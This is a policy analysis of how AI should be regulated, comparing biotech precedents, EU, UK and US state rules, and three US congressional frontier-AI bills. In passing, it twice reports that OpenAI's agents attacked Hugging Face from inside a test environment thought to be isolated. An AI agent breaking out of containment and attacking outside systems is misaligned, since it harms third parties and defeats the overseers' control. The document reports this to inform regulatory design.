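In 1986 American officials rejected a single statute for genetic engineering because it had too many uses. Supporters of AI statutes now give the variety of uses as a reason for one. Both can be right, because genetic engineering yielded many products that each had a fairly clear use, while a general-purpose AI model is one product with many uses. A vaccine went to the FDA and a pesticide to the Environmental Protection Agency, but the uses of a general-purpose model don't all fall under any one agency.

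The European directive also relied on identifiable uses, so a company that wanted to sell the same organism for a different use had to submit a separate notification. This was practical for maize, which a company might sell as seed or as animal feed. But the developer of a general-purpose model could not list its uses in advance, and an authority could not assess them one by one. Regulators who target the model itself must then rely on technical measures, which Wang and colleagues call poor proxies for many of the harms.

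The American precedent is therefore a good guide to task-specific AI. Software that reads scans or ranks job applicants has a specific use, and so a natural regulator, provided that regulator has the remit and the money. The salmon case also shows the need to check whether the old statute lets the agency act on the harm that people fear from the new product.

The AI Act's computing-power threshold can cause the same problem as Europe's old crop rules. Two models with the same abilities can fall on different sides of the threshold, much as two identical plants did under those rules, and an inspector cannot reliably tell from a finished model how much computation was used to train it. The Act is better protected than the crop rules were because the Commission can correct for this without new legislation.

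European legislators were also able to relax their rules on gene-edited plants partly because scientists had gathered years of evidence on the plants' safety. Evidence on AI goes out of date much faster, so regulators cannot rely on experience in the same way to justify lighter rules.

The 1990 directive's "step by step" principle does not depend on a product having a single use. Researchers had to reduce an organism's containment gradually, and could take each new step only if their assessment of the earlier ones showed that it was safe. An authority could require the same of AI agents, which would move from an isolated test to limited internal use and then to release. But it would be hard to know that the test was really isolated, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside one.

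## Whether novelty settles the form of regulation

A new AI regulator, an existing cyber security agency or a unit inside a government department could make developers release AI agents in stages. A legislature cannot choose between them just by establishing that the risk is new. Lawmakers have left some old harms and some new risks to existing regulators and have passed new laws for others of both kinds, although both sides of the dispute over AI tend to assume that old harms should stay with existing regulators and that new risks need a new law.

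| | Existing or specialist authorities | A law written for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old harms | British privacy, equality and communications regulators | The EU AI Act's high-risk tier; Colorado's AI Act |
| New risks | Controls on dangerous pathogens; cyber security agencies | The EU's systemic-risk chapter; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |

### Old harms

Britain's approach to regulating AI is less sectoral than ministers suggest. Of the three regulators who gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February, only Ofcom regulates particular sectors. The privacy and equality regulators cover the whole economy. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said its remit ran from training a model to the app on somebody's phone. Britain therefore already relies on statutes that apply across sectors, but they are about personal data and discrimination, not AI.

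Colorado legislators, like the EU, dealt with discrimination through a statute about AI. Their act of May 2024 requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the effects of their systems and inform consumers. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026). Legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) described the delay as lasting "until at least June 2026". The act is the only state law that President Trump named as an example of excessive regulation in his executive order of December 2025.

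Illinois legislators addressed much the same harm by amending the state's Human Rights Act. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for employers there to use AI to hire or dismiss people in a way that discriminates, or without telling them. Victims can sue, which Colorado's act does not allow. The Colorado act is instead meant to make companies look for bias before it causes harm.

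A general duty to avoid bias also leaves open how to define fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. Legislators writing a single statute for every field can hardly choose among them, but a regulator that knows lending or recruitment might.

### New risks

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for California legislators from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, treats the two technologies as separate problems because they have different purposes and fail in different ways. The state's frontier model law, SB 53, followed that September.

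SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

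New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They have 72 hours to report. Legislators put the office that oversees these developers inside the state's financial regulator, so even this dedicated law relies partly on an existing agency. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

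Specialist agencies regulate some of the same risks at a different point. American laboratories need approval under the Federal Select Agent Program to keep the most dangerous pathogens, whether or not a model helped plan their work. But *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, an American research group, puts that programme and the biological weapons statute among the "somewhat less promising" existing powers for dealing with frontier models. It rates export controls more highly, along with the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. The ranking makes sense because pathogen rules control materials and laboratories and give officials no power over a model.

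British ministers want to strengthen the security of essential services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that MPs would assess the bill against evidence from AI companies, including how they test models and report incidents. This is a fair test of the specialist route, because a hospital with better defences is safer from every attacker but still doesn't know what an AI developer has found in its laboratory.

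Loss of control is the exception, because here novelty does limit the government's choice. AISI studies the risk but has no power over developers, and no older agency has the subject in its remit, so the government cannot give the job to an existing regulator.

### What else decides the form

Curl and Rozenshtein list seven factors for lawmakers designing a rule about AI, and whether the harm is new is not one of them. The factors include whether to prevent a harm or respond to it, who could avoid it at the lowest cost, and whether anyone can enforce the rule.

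The form of regulation depends partly on who holds the information. Only the developer sees how a recruitment tool performs across hundreds of employers or what its unreleased agents have done, so a regulator that deals solely with deployers will miss both. Malcolm told MPs and peers that working with engineers at the start of a product's life was among the most effective things the privacy regulator does. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules become less targeted the further up the supply chain they apply. A limit on a model, unlike a limit on one application, affects every honest use of the model.

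Reversibility determines how long an authority can wait before acting. A lender can reconsider a refused loan, so a complaint and a correction may be enough. Nobody can recall an engineered virus or a published model, so an authority that can act only after their release is of little use, even if it is well funded.

The need for uniform rules tends to move regulation to central authorities. EU legislators wanted one AI law partly to keep trade open between member states. In the United States, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that, in an ideal world, the federal government would be its main regulator. The case for one national rule is weaker for a school's use of exam software.

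Staffing may be the most practical constraint. Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them could earn more at the companies they would be inspecting. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives about $15 million a year. A draft bill of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million and let CAISI pay experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Dividing these people among a dozen agencies would leave each with too few. The case for separate agencies is stronger for AI used in a hospital ward or a hiring department, where the scarce knowledge is about the setting.

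Whether a harm can be reversed, who is best placed to prevent it, and whether an existing regulator can handle it often point to a different form of regulation than novelty does. Sexual deepfakes are an old harm, but British and EU legislators gave developers new duties because a victim cannot withdraw a picture and the company running the generator is best placed to refuse to make it. A bank that answers customers' questions with another company's model faces a new risk because it relies on a system it did not build. But the model's mistakes can usually be corrected, and the bank's regulator already has staff who understand banks, so an AI statute would add little.

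### Medicines, the internet and electricity

British politicians and regulators have argued about the form of regulation mainly through analogies. At the February hearing with regulators, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to the drug industry, which is also a big business that employs many people and does enormous good but can cause serious harm. She argued that no developed country would think of doing without a medicines regulator. The three regulators confirmed that none of them could refuse approval for a new AI product. Organisations must consult the privacy regulator about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

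The comparison with medicines works well for information and reversibility, since a drug company knows far more about its product than anyone else does and some side effects are permanent. It works less well for the method of approval. A medicines regulator licenses a drug for a stated condition, after trials that measure whether patients with that condition get better, but a general-purpose model has no stated condition. LawAI, relying on an article by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, calls a licensing regime for frontier AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration "probably a bad idea". A licensing authority could test for a short list of dangerous abilities instead, but a pass would mean only that the model lacked those abilities.

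Narayan, at the later hearing, thought AI was more like the internet. No company makes the internet, so nobody could have applied for a licence to release it, and governments mostly regulated the banks, shops and social networks that used it. But frontier models come from a few companies that an authority can identify. The internet is also an awkward precedent for leaving AI to existing regulators, since Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act and now has to extend it to chatbots.

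Andrew Breeze of Ofcom recalled the rush to compare ChatGPT with fire and electricity. He thought the real question was whether AI is a general-purpose technology, which governments normally leave to the sectors it affects, or a "this-time-is-different situation" that needs something more like a medicines regulator.

The history of electricity regulation suggests that a general-purpose technology can have its own regulator for production and supply while many other authorities deal with its use. LawAI describes how American towns regulated the power industry first, states took over from 1907, and Congress gave a federal commission control of wholesale sales between states in 1935. States and towns still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. Breeze was open to a similar arrangement for AI. If ministers created a co-ordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters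 within Ofcom's expertise. Someone would still have to decide whether a given chatbot was a companion or a therapist.

### A single regulator or five approaches

The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It wants Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions. Its chapter on remedies covers prior approval for high-risk activities, duties of due diligence, and transparency. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain, so it could deal directly with developers as well as with the employers or police forces that buy their systems.

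The main objection to a dedicated AI regulator is that Britain already has regulators for most of these risks. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson of the equality commission told the committee that AI "is not one thing", since it ranges from facial recognition to general chatbots. She wanted ministers to fund the existing bodies first and pay for them to work together. Ministers had also argued in 2023 that a dedicated regulator would conflict with the specialist regulators.

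Supporters can reply that voluntary co-operation has produced little. Ofcom and the privacy regulator share an office and belong to the same forum of digital regulators, but the only joint work through that forum that Breeze could point to was a one-off project on fairness in AI. Money would also not give any existing regulator the power to refuse approval. This reply is convincing on co-ordination and prior checks, but less convincing as a case for one body to judge prisons, hiring and frontier models, because that body would need to duplicate other regulators' knowledge. Breeze's idea of delegation would help if the AI Bill made clear who decides when two regulators disagree.

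Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that no single approach would be enough. It proposed five that would work together:

- targeted laws and rules for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm;
- international co-operation and a convention on AI safety.

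This design suits a government that can't predict which risks will matter. Existing regulators could handle most known risks, while the duty to prevent harm would cover dangers that nobody has yet listed. The committee also wants ministers to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws fit together. The committee would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which would draw on AISI's expertise and answer to Parliament.

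The five layers could overlap, and companies may not know which one applies to them. A more serious weakness is that British duties would be hard to enforce against the foreign firms behind most of the leading models. The committee's answer is the proposed convention, and it has called for evidence on the idea ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A convention would take years and might fail. The committee also argues that safety rules would help growth, because people will not adopt systems they distrust. It cites OECD estimates that imply AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but these do not show how much of that gain depends on regulation.

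### Three bills in Congress

Congress has no general AI law, although it passed an act against non-consensual intimate images in 2025. By early December 2026 it had three serious proposals on frontier models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

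| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Form | Discussion draft | Bill introduced on 3 December | Revised bill |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards | Approval before release | Evaluation, without binding federal standards |
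| Stronger state laws | Kept | Kept | Kept |

All three concern frontier models, so the agencies that already police the use of AI would presumably carry on. The Federal Trade Commission pursues misleading claims about AI, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain it. Congress still has to decide who may stop a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gave the federal government only one way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government had to justify its order, and then appeal to the courts. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. Having only one route prevents several agencies from issuing conflicting orders, but a cyber agency with better information would have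 to persuade somebody else to act.

Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before sale, so the act would cover the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research.

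Their main criticism is that most of these measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately. Someone would first have to notice the emergency, and until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would know mostly what companies chose to disclose, along with whatever outside auditors found. The White House has told frontier developers to hire such auditors by 31 December.

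The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is closest to Chakrabarti's medicines regulator and open to the same objection, that an approval means little if nobody can say what a model must be safe for. A defender of the bill can reply that, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If officials are already deciding which models may be released, a statute could at least set out the grounds for those decisions and a way to challenge them.

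Critics of the FRONTIER Act can say that it leaves too much to the companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders in a letter to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. A bill without such standards does not meet that request. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a supporter who praised the July version for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates". That version covered companies based on how much they spent on AI research, which spares small firms and does not rely on computing power as a measure of danger. Standards also go out of date quickly. Still, if a developer disagrees with its independent assessor, the regulator will find it harder to justify an order without a standard to enforce.

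### State laws that single out AI

The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, a change from the previous 18 months. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to preempt, or override, state law by barring states from enforcing AI-specific rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though Baker Botts notes that the order could not overturn any of them by itself.

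Trahan and Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a compromise in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan's office said would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also thought it could preempt all three. A critic in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". An opposing group's survey found that 56 per cent of Obernolte's constituents opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk, though a campaign's own poll is weak evidence.

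In July, the sponsors narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal bill covered. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. In a release on Capitol Releases, one supporter still wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. A Senate draft in September revived the idea of a wider override, combining preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

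Proposals for preemption often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but the meaning of the phrase is unsettled. LawAI says only that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids copying an artist's voice without permission by any technical means, so its text does not single out AI, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. Lawyers also disagree about whether the exemption covers older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. LawAI found no court decision that settles these points and expects years of litigation.

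A broad override with this exemption would keep much of the law on amplified risks but remove most of the state law on novel ones, even if Congress had put nothing in its place. A state can usually write a rule against an old harm in neutral terms, as Tennessee did. It could keep a general ban on discrimination in hiring, though Illinois might lose its amendment that mentions AI. But no state can write a neutral law that makes developers publish a safety framework for frontier models, because no other industry makes such models.

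LawAI recommends that Congress first decide how to regulate something and then preempt only state laws on that subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did this by stopping states from regulating fares, routes and services while leaving them in charge of matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. The July FRONTIER Act followed much the same principle. Defenders of preemption worry that states will regulate too early and lock in bad rules. LawAI takes this worry seriously but calls it speculative, because the state laws then in force put no significant burden on AI companies.

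Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman who backed the July bill, wanted uniform standards instead of fifty sets. Leaving states free to go further gives up some of that uniformity, though Jacobs defends it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A company that sells one model nationwide is likely to follow the strictest state's rules, as Baker Botts advises its clients to do. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) therefore treats California's decisions about how to carry out SB 53 as important well beyond the state. Californian officials can set safety rules for people in Utah, who have no vote in California.
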